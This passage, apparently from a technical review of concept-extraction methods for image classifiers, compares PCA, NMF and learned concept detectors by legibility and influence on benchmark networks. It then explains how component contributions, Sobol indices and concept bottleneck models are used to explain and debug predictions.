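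### Why PCA scores so low

PCA requires perpendicular components, and an obvious explanation is that concept directions are not perpendicular. An ablation study by Doumanoglou and colleagues suggests that this is at most a small part of the problem. They trained detectors that also had to be perpendicular, then removed the constraint and added their new losses step by step. These are the results for ResNet-18 with 448 directions:

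| Method | Precision | Recall | Average precision | S¹ | S² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 18.1 | 5.6 |
| Perpendicular detectors | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 54.3 | 26.4 |
| Constraint removed | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 40.9 | 19.1 |
| With focal sparsity and overactivity losses | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 47.1 | 29.0 |
| With uncertainty alignment (EDDP-U) | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 47.5 | 32.1 |

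The perpendicular detectors have nearly five times PCA's S² under the same geometric constraint. The difference comes mainly from optimizing for groups of patches with little overlap instead of for variance, and to a lesser extent from the learned thresholds. PCA also mixed eye and wheel in the earlier example, even though their directions were almost perpendicular.

The high ranks also lower PCA's averages. Because its components are nested, raising the rank from 384 to 512 keeps the first 384 components and adds 128. S¹ rises from 16.6 to 19.4, or 0.022 per added component, compared with an average of 0.043 for the first 384. The number of different names barely changes, from 64 to 63. At a rank of 50 or 100, PCA's mean precision might well look better. S² is a fairer measure here because weak components do not lower it, but PCA still does badly on it. Scoring the bottom end of each component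 as well would help, but if the bottom ends found as many concepts as the top ends, and equally well, S² would at most double to about 11.

At high ranks, NMF may return most of the channels almost unchanged, as noted earlier, and its scores fit this. With 448 components it has a precision of 0.67 and an S² of 18.2, close to the 0.69 and 18.7 of the 512 single channels. On the other networks with ReLU, NMF's S² at seven eighths of full rank is also within 15 per cent of the channels' score. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how NMF performs at lower ranks, where it has to combine channels. Fitting NMF on 2 × 2 maps also put it at a disadvantage with small objects.

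The ablation is less favourable to EDDP than the main tables are. On ResNet-18, the perpendicular detectors beat EDDP-U in coverage, recall, F1, CLIP distance, S¹ and mean IoU, while EDDP-U is better in redundancy, precision, average precision and S². On EfficientNet, perpendicular detectors with the alignment loss have an S¹ of 52.9, above PCA's 42.3, and an S² of 16.4, almost equal to EDDP-U's 16.5. PCA therefore beats one type of learned detector on that network but not the older perpendicular type. On ResNet-50, the full method is ahead on both scores, with an S¹ of 162.9 against 137.8 and an S² of 34.2 against 33.0.

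Most of the improvement over NMF comes from grouping the patches. Using the classifier's output adds about 3 points of S² on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and half a point on EfficientNet, but it slightly lowers S² for perpendicular detectors on ResNet-18. CBE's version of this idea had a larger effect in the 2024 results, where it raised S² on ResNet-50 by 46 per cent over UIBE.

CBE also changed which concepts the detectors picked out. On ResNet-50, the number of detectors named after actions rose from 140 to 1,082, and the number named after textures fell from 665 to 37. On ResNet-18, scene detectors increased from 117 to 258. Doumanoglou and colleagues consider this shift plausible for networks trained to recognise actions and scenes. But it may make the detectors less useful, since a detector for baseball fields explains little about why a network predicted "baseball field".

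Their paper adds an impurity score, S³, which is lower when detectors match only the concept they are named after. On ResNet-18, it is 0.0272 for the channels, 0.0259 for UIBE and 0.0256 for CBE. These differences are hard to interpret because a set of detectors that overlapped with no concept would score 1/√1197, or 0.0289. Nearly all of the score comes from imperfect matches to the assigned names, which S¹ already measures.

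### Legibility and influence

The ranking is almost reversed on the influence score I¹. PCA scores highest on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and ties for highest on Inception-v3 and EfficientNet. The exception is VGG16, where EDDP-U scores 0.91 and PCA and NMF both score 0.87. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that less legible directions affect many classes because they represent complex interactions, while legible directions affect only specific classes.

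The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from ResNet-18, where I¹ is 0.73 for PCA, 0.69 for NMF and 0.59 for EDDP-U. On EfficientNet, PCA and EDDP-U differ by 0.01 in influence and 0.48 in precision. On ResNet-50, NMF and EDDP-U both have an influence of 0.85, but precision is 0.57 for NMF and 0.78 for EDDP-U. On VGG16, EDDP-U is ahead in influence and most measures of legibility.

I¹ is also a poor test of the explanation, because even a direction that raises only a few classes can reach the maximum score. The ablation study offers a better measure, the number of directions that affect at least one class significantly more than random directions do:

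| Network | Variant | Precision | I¹ | Significant directions | Significant direction–class pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (448) | EDDP-U | 0.83 | 0.59 | 264 | 1,565 |
| ResNet-18 (448) | EDDP-C | 0.82 | 0.61 | 304 | 1,692 |
| EfficientNet (1,120) | EDDP-U | 0.76 | 0.94 | 107 | 243 |
| EfficientNet (1,120) | EDDP-C | 0.74 | 0.94 | 673 | 1,484 |
| ResNet-50 (1,792) | EDDP-U | 0.78 | 0.85 | 393 | 570 |
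| ResNet-50 (1,792) | EDDP-C | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1,353 | 3,913 |

On EfficientNet, EDDP-C has six times as many significant directions as EDDP-U, with the same I¹. On ResNet-50, it has more than three times as many, with a slightly lower I¹. Precision is only 0.02 lower in each case, so EDDP-C's detectors have much more influence than EDDP-U's and are almost as interpretable.

The last column supports half of the explanation. A significant EDDP-C direction affects an average of 5.6 classes on ResNet-18, 2.2 on EfficientNet and 2.9 on ResNet-50. The strict correction for multiple comparisons probably hides some weaker effects, but legible directions still seem to have a targeted influence. Confirming the other half would require the same counts for PCA and NMF. Doumanoglou and colleagues use these counts only in the ablation study and rely on I¹ for the comparison with PCA and NMF.

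They draw further support from Pattern-CAVs, which are encoding directions that an analyst estimates from labelled examples. For each concept name and class, the Pattern-CAV had more influence than EDDP's directions with the same name in 34 per cent of cases. Because this is below half, they conclude that the supervised, more legible directions are less influential.

Half is the wrong benchmark. Written out, their criterion is

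p = (number of EDDP directions at least as influential as the Pattern-CAV) / N < 0.05 / N

where N is the number of EDDP directions with that name. The smallest value of p above zero is 1/N, so the Pattern-CAV wins only if it beats every one of the N directions. If all of them were equally influential apart from chance, it would win with probability 1/(N + 1), which is a half for one direction and a third for two. On this network, 407 detectors above the cut-off share 269 names, or about 1.5 per name. Ties also count against the Pattern-CAV, and ties are likely if many sensitivities are at or near 1. A result of 34 per cent is thus compatible with equal influence.

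### The synthetic task that PCA and NMF never attempted

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested EDDP on synthetic patches that each contain one of three concepts. The amount of that concept lies between 2.75 and 5, and the amounts of the other two lie between 0 and 2.25. Two distractors with amounts from 0 to 5 add unrelated variation, and a constant of 10 keeps all eight channels positive. EDDP recovered the encoding directions and learned three detectors that each found one concept with an IoU of 1.

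They did not run PCA, NMF or k-means on these data. They argue that theory rules out all three: NMF components cannot have negative entries, as some of the true directions do; k-means centres lie among the positive data points; and PCA requires perpendicular directions, which the true ones are not. This argument is correct about recovering the encoding directions exactly, but it doesn't show whether the methods could detect the concepts, which is what the IoU measures.

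K-means can group patches correctly without finding the encoding directions. Suppose, to simplify the task, that all concepts and distractors have perpendicular directions and that the three cluster centres are the means of the three true groups. None of these centres is an encoding direction, but the difference between two of them is 2.75(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the encoding directions. A patch is closer to the first centre exactly when it contains more of concept 1 than of concept 2. A concept that is present always has an amount of at least 2.75, and an absent one at most 2.25, so k-means assigns every patch correctly. If the directions are not perpendicular, distractors can push some patches across the boundary. How many would depend on the angles and would have to be found by experiment.

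The argument also doesn't extend to semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in its components. The artificial embeddings are a sum of three concepts, two distractors and a constant, each in a non-negative amount, so semi-NMF with six components can represent the true solution with zero error. But it might return a different solution with the same error, for the reasons given earlier.

### The gap to supervised detectors

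To see how scores such as an S² of 32 compare with what is achievable, Doumanoglou and colleagues used IBD (Interpretable Basis Decomposition), which trains one linear classifier per concept on Broden's labels. They trained it on ResNet-18 for the names that Network Dissection had given to 512 EDDP-C detectors. They also tried two modifications of EDDP. One merges all detectors with the same name into a single detector that fires when any of them does. The other uses labels to choose the thresholds that give the best F1.

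| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision | S¹ | S² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD (supervised) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| EDDP-C | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 50.3 | 37.0 |
| EDDP-C, merged by name | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| EDDP-C, supervised thresholds | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 | – | – |

EDDP is nearly as precise as the supervised classifiers but finds only a third as many of the labelled patches. This is partly because its thresholds are strict, since better ones raise F1 from 0.29 to 0.49. Changing the thresholds does not affect average precision, which is 0.47 for EDDP and 0.77 for IBD, so the directions themselves also fit the labelled concepts less well. The channels have an S² of 18.7 on the same network, so EDDP-C's score is about halfway between theirs and IBD's. The comparison slightly favours EDDP, because its own detectors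 determined which concepts IBD had to learn.

Merging detectors with the same name raises recall, which Doumanoglou and colleagues take as a sign that these detectors capture different parts of the data. Merging also lowers S², from 37.0 when only the best detector for each name counts to 30.8, so adding the other detectors often reduces IoU. Some detectors that share a name probably do capture separate parts of one concept, while others detect something else but matched the same label best.

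The same comparison casts doubt on an earlier result. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* reports that UIBE had a higher S¹ than IBD on ResNet-18 and VGG16, but a lower S². It suggests that supervised methods may be limited because they learn only one direction per concept. But on VGG16 even the single channels had a higher S¹ than IBD, which makes it more likely that IBD scored lower because it had to learn 660 objects and parts, including rare and difficult ones. Network Dissection gave each unsupervised detector the name that fitted it best, and many detectors could share an easy name. In the 2025 comparison, where IBD only had to learn names that EDDP had found, IBD had the higher S¹ with roughly half as many detectors.

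### Who ran the comparison, and on what

The researchers who proposed the detectors also ran the baselines. EDDP uses loss weights from CBE's label-based search, so it had been tuned for S², Broden and ResNet-18, the network on which it later did particularly well. PCA has little to tune except its threshold, but a similar search could have tuned NMF's rank, starting point and map resolution. The results on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are better evidence because the loss weights weren't tuned on those networks, and EDDP's advantage holds there too. The spreads in the published tables measure variation among the detectors in one set, not between training runs.

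Almost all the measures of legibility depend on Broden's labels, and no people judged the results. EDDP does better on CLIP distance, which does not need the labels, on all five networks, but only for each detector's 100 most confident images. The human study by Zhang and colleagues independently supports PCA's low ranking, but no comparable study exists for EDDP.

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left a comparison with sparse autoencoders to future work. No other group seems to have repeated their five-network comparison. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) provide the closest independent evidence in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted PCA, semi-NMF, k-means and a sparse autoencoder to pooled ImageNet activations of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. They then scored the results on ADE20K,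 a collection of scenes with labelled regions that none of the methods had used. For each labelled class, they looked for the single component that best predicted it.

| Method | Active components per patch | Mean average precision | Classes with average precision of at least 0.3 | Precision in top 16 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
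| Semi-NMF | 256 | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 379 | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |

Here PCA and semi-NMF find the same number of classes, whereas NMF's S² was about three to five times PCA's on the four networks where Doumanoglou and colleagues ran both. The scoring may explain some of the difference. Beattie and colleagues fit a small logistic classifier to each component, and its weight can be negative, so a PCA component presumably gets credit when its low values mark a concept. The studies also differ in that semi-NMF has weaker constraints than NMF and the network is of another type. The strongest patches of a semi-NMF component are still purer than those of a PCA component (0.696 against 0.612), which agrees with what participants in the human study saw.

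The autoencoder had 16,384 components, so it had many more chances to match a class than PCA or semi-NMF. Having more components does not guarantee more matches, since k-means had the same number of clusters and matched the fewest classes. Still, a fairer test would give every method the same number of components. It would also include learned binary detectors, which neither group has yet compared with an autoencoder.

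## Explaining predictions with one shared set of components

A class-agnostic factorisation finds components without using classes, so an analyst has to work out afterwards how they affect the classifier's decisions. For example, finding a wheel component does not show how wheels affect the score for "school bus". If only average pooling and a linear layer follow the chosen feature map, a short calculation is enough. At earlier layers, the analyst has to test how the rest of the network responds.

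### Splitting a class score into contributions

Each patch embedding xₚ is the sum of what the components rebuild and a residual rₚ, the part they miss:

xₚ = Σⱼ uₚⱼ vⱼ + rₚ

Here vⱼ is component j and uₚⱼ is its coefficient in patch p. The score of class c is the inner product of the class's weight vector g_c with the mean embedding, plus a constant b_c. Inserting the sum gives

S_c = Σⱼ ūⱼ (g_c · vⱼ) + g_c · r̄ + b_c

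where ūⱼ and r̄ are averages over the image's patches. Zhang and colleagues use this split in ICE. They call g_c · vⱼ the importance of the component for the class, and it is the same for every image. Multiplying it by the mean coefficient gives the component's contribution to the score of one particular image. PCA adds the term g_c · μ, because its components rebuild only the difference from the mean embedding μ.

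In the eye and wheel example, suppose the class "animal" has weights (1, 0, −0.5) and a constant of zero. An image consists of two patches, a strong eye (6, 2, 0) and a weak wheel (0, 1, 3). Their inner products with the class weights are 6 and −1.5, so the score is the average, 2.25. The table splits this score with both methods.

| Term | Mean coefficient | Weight for "animal" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
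| NMF: eye (3, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| NMF: wheel (0, 1, 3) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| PCA: mean (2.25, 1.5, 2.25) | – | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| PCA: contrast (1, 0, −1) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| PCA: strength (3, 2, 3) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Both splits add up to exactly 2.25. With NMF, the eye raises the score and the wheel lowers it. With PCA, half of the score comes from the mean, which contributes the same amount to every image, so it cannot explain why this one scored high. The other half comes from the contrast between eyes and wheels, and the wheel's negative effect no longer appears as a separate entry.

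### A table of classes by components

With a shared set of components, the same mean coefficients serve every class. Only the weights change. Suppose a class "vehicle" has the weights (−0.5, 0, 1), also with a constant of zero. For the same image, NMF gives:

| Class | Eye weight | Wheel weight | Eye contribution | Wheel contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 3 | −1.5 | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
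| Vehicle | −1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

For 1,000 classes and 500 components, a single matrix multiplication produces all 500,000 weights. Each row of the resulting matrix shows which components count for and against a class, and each column shows which classes a component affects. ICE factorises each class separately, so its classes don't share components, and a component fitted to zebras may leave a large residual in a picture of a lorry.

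The table also helps explain why the classifier chose one class over another. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities, and it can be split among the components in the same way. In the example, "animal" leads by 2.25. The eye contributes 4.5 to this difference and the wheel contributes −2.25.

These differences are more reliable than the individual weights. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but the table changes. For example, adding (0, 10, 0) to both classes would raise all four component weights by 10, and the wheel would then appear to support "animal" with a weight of 8.5. Subtracting each column's average over the classes removes this ambiguity.

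The residual is also worth checking. Suppose the analyst had run NMF at rank 1, which returns the blend (3, 2, 3). Its mean coefficient in the image is 0.75, and its weight is 1.5 for both classes, so it contributes 1.125 to each. The residual term is 1.125 for "animal" and −1.125 for "vehicle". The component therefore explains none of the difference between the classes, although it appears to account for half of the animal score. Fidelity summarises such failures over many images. For a single explanation, it is better to compare the residual's contribution to the score difference with the full difference.

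### When the rest of the network is not linear

At earlier layers, the usual substitute for a fixed weight is a directional derivative, the rate at which a class score changes when the activations move slightly along the component. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced this approach as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which reports the share of a class's images in which the derivative is positive. Zhang and colleagues average the derivatives instead:

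importance = average over a of [h(a + εv) − h(a − εv)] / 2ε

where h is the class score computed from the activations a, and ε is a very small step. They recommend averaging over images related to the concept, since a derivative measured elsewhere may differ. If h is linear, the derivative is constant and the average adds nothing.

A derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a later layer caps a score at 1, so the score is min(1, u), and an image has a coefficient of u = 2. The derivative is zero, yet removing the component would lower the score from 1 to 0. Fel and colleagues also say in the CRAFT paper that the gradients of neural networks are noisy, and noisier for layers farther from the output.

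They therefore use total Sobol indices, a measure from sensitivity analysis. The method multiplies each coefficient by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network to get an output Y. The index of component i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all M except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every multiplier except Mᵢ is fixed, so it includes any effect component i has in combination with others. If the output were the product M₁M₂, so that both components had to be present, each index would be 4/7. The two indices would add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

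For a linear head, the index reduces to cᵢ² / Σⱼ cⱼ², where cᵢ is the component's contribution. In the example, the contributions of 3 and −0.75 give 0.94 for the eye and 0.06 for the wheel. Squaring removes the sign, so the index shows how much a component matters but not whether it supports the class. The index also suits NMF better than PCA, because reducing a coefficient to zero removes the component in NMF but sets it to its average level in PCA.

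Fel and colleagues compared the two measures by removing components in order of importance and recording the class score, then repeating the test by adding components instead. On more than 100,000 images, the score fell faster during removal and rose faster during addition with the Sobol order than with the TCAV order. They found the same with PCA and ICA components. The test somewhat favours Sobol indices, because removing a component entirely is much closer to what the random multipliers do than to the tiny step of a derivative.

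A large shared set also makes Sobol indices slow to compute. Common estimators of the total Sobol index compare pairs of runs that differ in one multiplier, so 500 components and 32 random starting points require about 16,000 runs of the later layers per image. Each run returns the scores of all classes. Derivatives need one backward pass per class, regardless of the number of components. An analyst could use derivatives to select a few dozen candidates for an image and compute Sobol indices only for those, though this would miss components whose effect has saturated.

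### Training a new classifier on the components

Another approach is to replace the original last layer instead of explaining it. A concept bottleneck model computes scores for a set of concepts and predicts the class from those scores alone. These models usually need concept labels or a list of concepts written in advance. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) uses NMF components instead.

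The method keeps the pretrained network fixed and measures the cosine similarity between an image's feature vector and each component. A selection step called TopK subtracts a learned offset from the similarities, keeps the k highest, and sets the others to zero. A linear layer with few nonzero weights then predicts the class. Selection is necessary because the similarity between two non-negative vectors is above zero whenever they share an active channel. For example, even the weak eye has a similarity of 0.1 to the wheel component.

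It is not entirely clear whether the factorisation pooled the classes. The paper gives a formula that factorises the activations of the whole dataset and describes the components as shared, which implies that it did. But the numbers of components (3,000 for ImageNet, 200 for CUB and 1,825 for Places365) are multiples of the numbers of classes, so separate factorisations with three, one and five components per class would give the same totals. The ImageNet set also has more components than ResNet-50 has channels, so if NMF did run on pooled data, it could have reached zero error without finding any concepts. In either case, the new linear layer is a single table of all classes by components.

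The table below gives accuracy in per cent. Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM are earlier bottleneck models that start from concept descriptions written by a language model.

| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.9 | 76.7 | 53.7 |
| NMF components, no selection | 79.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 |
| NMF components, TopK | 79.3 | 75.0 | 51.2 |
| Label-free CBM | 78.1 | 74.4 | 50.7 |
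| VLG-CBM | 78.8 | 75.4 | 51.7 |

TopK loses 1.6 points on ImageNet while using only 42 of 3,000 components per image. About five of those 42 account for 95 per cent of the predicted class's score. On Places365, TopK uses 162 components, and about 25 account for the same share. The loss on ImageNet is larger with other networks, reaching 4.1 points for Inception-v3 and 3.1 for a vision transformer.

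High accuracy alone does not show that the components are meaningful, because 3,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions almost certainly preserve everything a linear classifier needs except the length of the feature vector. Schrodi and colleagues found that as k became smaller, accuracy dropped quickly with random directions but stayed high with the NMF components. This comparison is better evidence that the components are meaningful than the accuracy table. They also inspected the nine strongest image crops for each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet components and judged that 12 mixed several concepts.

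An earlier version of the work, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024), includes a mistake that such a table can explain. In a case study on ten ImageNet classes, the model classified an electric ray as a stingray, with scores of 1.65 and 1.97. The researchers named the components themselves. These three mattered most:

| Component | Similarity (normalised) | Weight: electric ray / stingray | Contribution: electric ray / stingray |
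|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or green dots | 5.87 | 0.10 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 1.77 |
| Blue dotted ray skin | 2.45 | 0.36 / 0.68 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| Dotted ray skin | 1.30 | 0.48 / −0.72 | 0.62 / −0.93 |

The dots alone gave "stingray" an advantage of 1.18, and the blue dotted skin added 0.78. The plain dotted skin favoured the correct class by 1.56, which was not enough to outweigh them. Listing only the stingray row would have made blue dotted skin look like distinctive evidence, although it also supported "electric ray".

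Editing individual weights can correct such mistakes. In the 2025 version, Schrodi and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest changes and used the training images to choose the size of each change. For three misclassified images, the edits produced the right class and left overall accuracy at 79.3 per cent. However, the explanations describe the new model, whose table need not match the one that the original network's weights would give. The table is therefore weak evidence about why the original network made a decision.

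### Components in a graph

*Beyond Heatmaps* presents G-CBM, a bottleneck model that also records where components occur. It pools the classes, but each of its tasks has only two classes. One task separates ambulances from recreational vehicles in 2,943 ImageNet pictures. The other three separate melanomas from harmless moles in the skin image collections HAM10000, PH2 and Derm7pt.

The method cuts the training images into overlapping squares of 70 × 70 pixels and runs NMF on their activations. It uses the class-based score described earlier to choose the number of components, from 6 to 16. Part of that score rewards class-specific components. With two equally large classes, this part is about 0.5 for a component that both classes share and 1 for a component that appears in only one. For ResNet-50, the method selected 8 components for the vehicles and 9 to 12 for the skin images.

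For a new image, G-CBM drops coefficients below a threshold and builds a graph with one node per component. A small attention network combines the nodes and predicts the class. The next table compares the original architecture with G-CBM by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image of one class above a randomly chosen image of the other.

| Network (alone / G-CBM) | HAM10000 | PH2 | Derm7pt | ImageNet pair |
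|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.891 / 0.923 | 0.903 / 0.960 | 0.828 / 0.868 | 0.980 / 0.983 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.901 / 0.907 | 0.945 / 0.937 | 0.850 / 0.834 | 0.973 / 0.985 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.912 / 0.892 | 0.943 / 0.913 | 0.901 / 0.830 | 0.980 / 0.956 |

The 3.7 per cent gain applies only to ResNet-50. G-CBM does worse on all four tasks with MobileNetV2. The PH2 result with ResNet-50 is striking because only two components were active per image on average, but the test set contains only about 30 of PH2's 200 images.

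G-CBM can also use information that the components don't describe. Each node holds an average of whole patch embeddings, weighted by the component's coefficients, so the attention network receives thousands of numbers per image. When a linear layer replaced the attention network, the AUC on ResNet-50 fell below that of the original network on every task, to 0.850 on HAM10000 and 0.971 on the ImageNet pair.

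The component rankings carry information about the predictions. G-CBM ranks nodes by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's probability. On the ImageNet pair, removing nodes in this order gave an area under the deletion curve of 0.706, compared with 0.855 for a random order. The ranking ignores the gradient's sign, so it doesn't show which class a component makes more likely.

The same paper repeats the comparison of factorisation methods on its own tasks. On the ImageNet pair with ResNet-50, PCA had a slightly lower reconstruction error than NMF (0.38 against 0.40) but a higher instability (0.28 against 0.09). The single-class benchmark showed the same pattern, which suggests that it also holds when two classes are pooled.

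### Finding components that cause errors

A classifier may rely on a property that merely accompanies a class in its training data. In Waterbirds, an artificial dataset, 95 per cent of the training images show waterbirds on water backgrounds or landbirds on land. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) looks for such properties among NMF components. The method requires class labels for a set of held-out images, but no labels for the background.

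Their factorisation is class-conditioned. For each class, they collect the images that the network assigns to it, cut them into patches and extract ten components. They then examine the network's mistakes on that class. For each misclassified image, they move the activations a against the gradient of the loss L, towards the correct prediction:

a′ = a − d∇L

where d is the step size. A component gets a high score if this step tends to switch it on in images of the class that the network missed, and to switch it off in images that the network wrongly assigned to the class.

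With two classes and a linear head, the table of weights shows why this can work. If class 1 is correct and has probability p₁, the step is

a′ = a + d(1 − p₁)(g₁ − g₂)

so every correction moves along the same line, the difference between the two classes' weights. This line can favour both the bird's own features and the water behind it. But a waterbird that the network missed already shows a bird's features, so the step cannot switch them on. If it stands on land, the step can still switch on the water.

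For each class, Vitry and colleagues treat components that score above 0.55 as biased and subtract them from the activations. This requires one set of components for both classes, so they merge the separate sets and combine near-duplicates. A class-agnostic factorisation would produce a shared set directly. The table shows the effect on accuracy, in per cent. The worst group is the combination of class and accompanying property with the lowest accuracy. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the class is blond hair and the accompanying property is gender.

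| Components removed | Waterbirds: overall | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: overall | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 45.9 | 95.3 | 43.4 |
| High bias score | 86.4 | 63.8 | 94.9 | 53.8 |
| Same number at random | 84.8 | 43.7 | 94.1 | 45.4 |

On Waterbirds, the gain in the worst group clearly depends on which components are removed. This is less certain on CelebA, where the result for random removal has a standard error of 17.9 points. The selected CelebA components also correlate only weakly with the gender labels. The patches where one of these components is strongest mostly show the shape and length of hair, which can stand in for gender but may also be legitimate evidence of hair colour. Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that a bias can be spread over several components and that removing them may also remove useful features.

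### Important components that explain little

A large contribution doesn't make a component understandable. In the eye and wheel example, the PCA contrast component contributes half of the score but represents neither concept. In the human study of ICE, participants often failed to recognise PCA components, although all the candidates had high weights for the class. Conversely, everyone may recognise a sky component that has almost no weight for any of the likely classes. An analyst should therefore measure importance and legibility separately and report both.

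Even components that are important and easy to recognise may not help people predict a classifier's output. Fel and colleagues showed participants images with the network's predictions and CRAFT's explanations, then asked them to predict its output for new images. Averaged over three sessions, their accuracy was 94 per cent when the network had to tell huskies from wolves, compared with 62 per cent for people who saw no explanations. When it classified leaves, accuracy was 86 per cent with CRAFT and 75 per cent without explanations. For two species of fox, accuracy was 52 per cent with CRAFT and 60 per cent without explanations, and none of the other explanation methods clearly helped with that task either.

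A component can also be important because it represents a whole class. Schrodi and colleagues report that their model typically needs only one component to predict "goldfish", "pool table" or "crossword", but many more for classes such as "golden retriever". If the goldfish component responds to everything about a goldfish, the explanation just repeats the prediction. In the table of classes by components, such a component's column has one large entry, and the rest are small. A high share of strongest patches from a single class can be a warning sign of such a component, even though G-CBM's rule favors a high share.

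Running NMF again at an earlier layer, as CRAFT does, may split such a component into parts. Fel and colleagues tested this by asking people to find the odd one out among five image crops. Non-experts succeeded 61 per cent of the time with the original components and 67 per cent with the parts (p = 0.043). For experts, the increase from 70 to 75 per cent was not significant. Because the parts lie in an earlier layer, the analyst has to estimate their importance with derivatives or Sobol indices.
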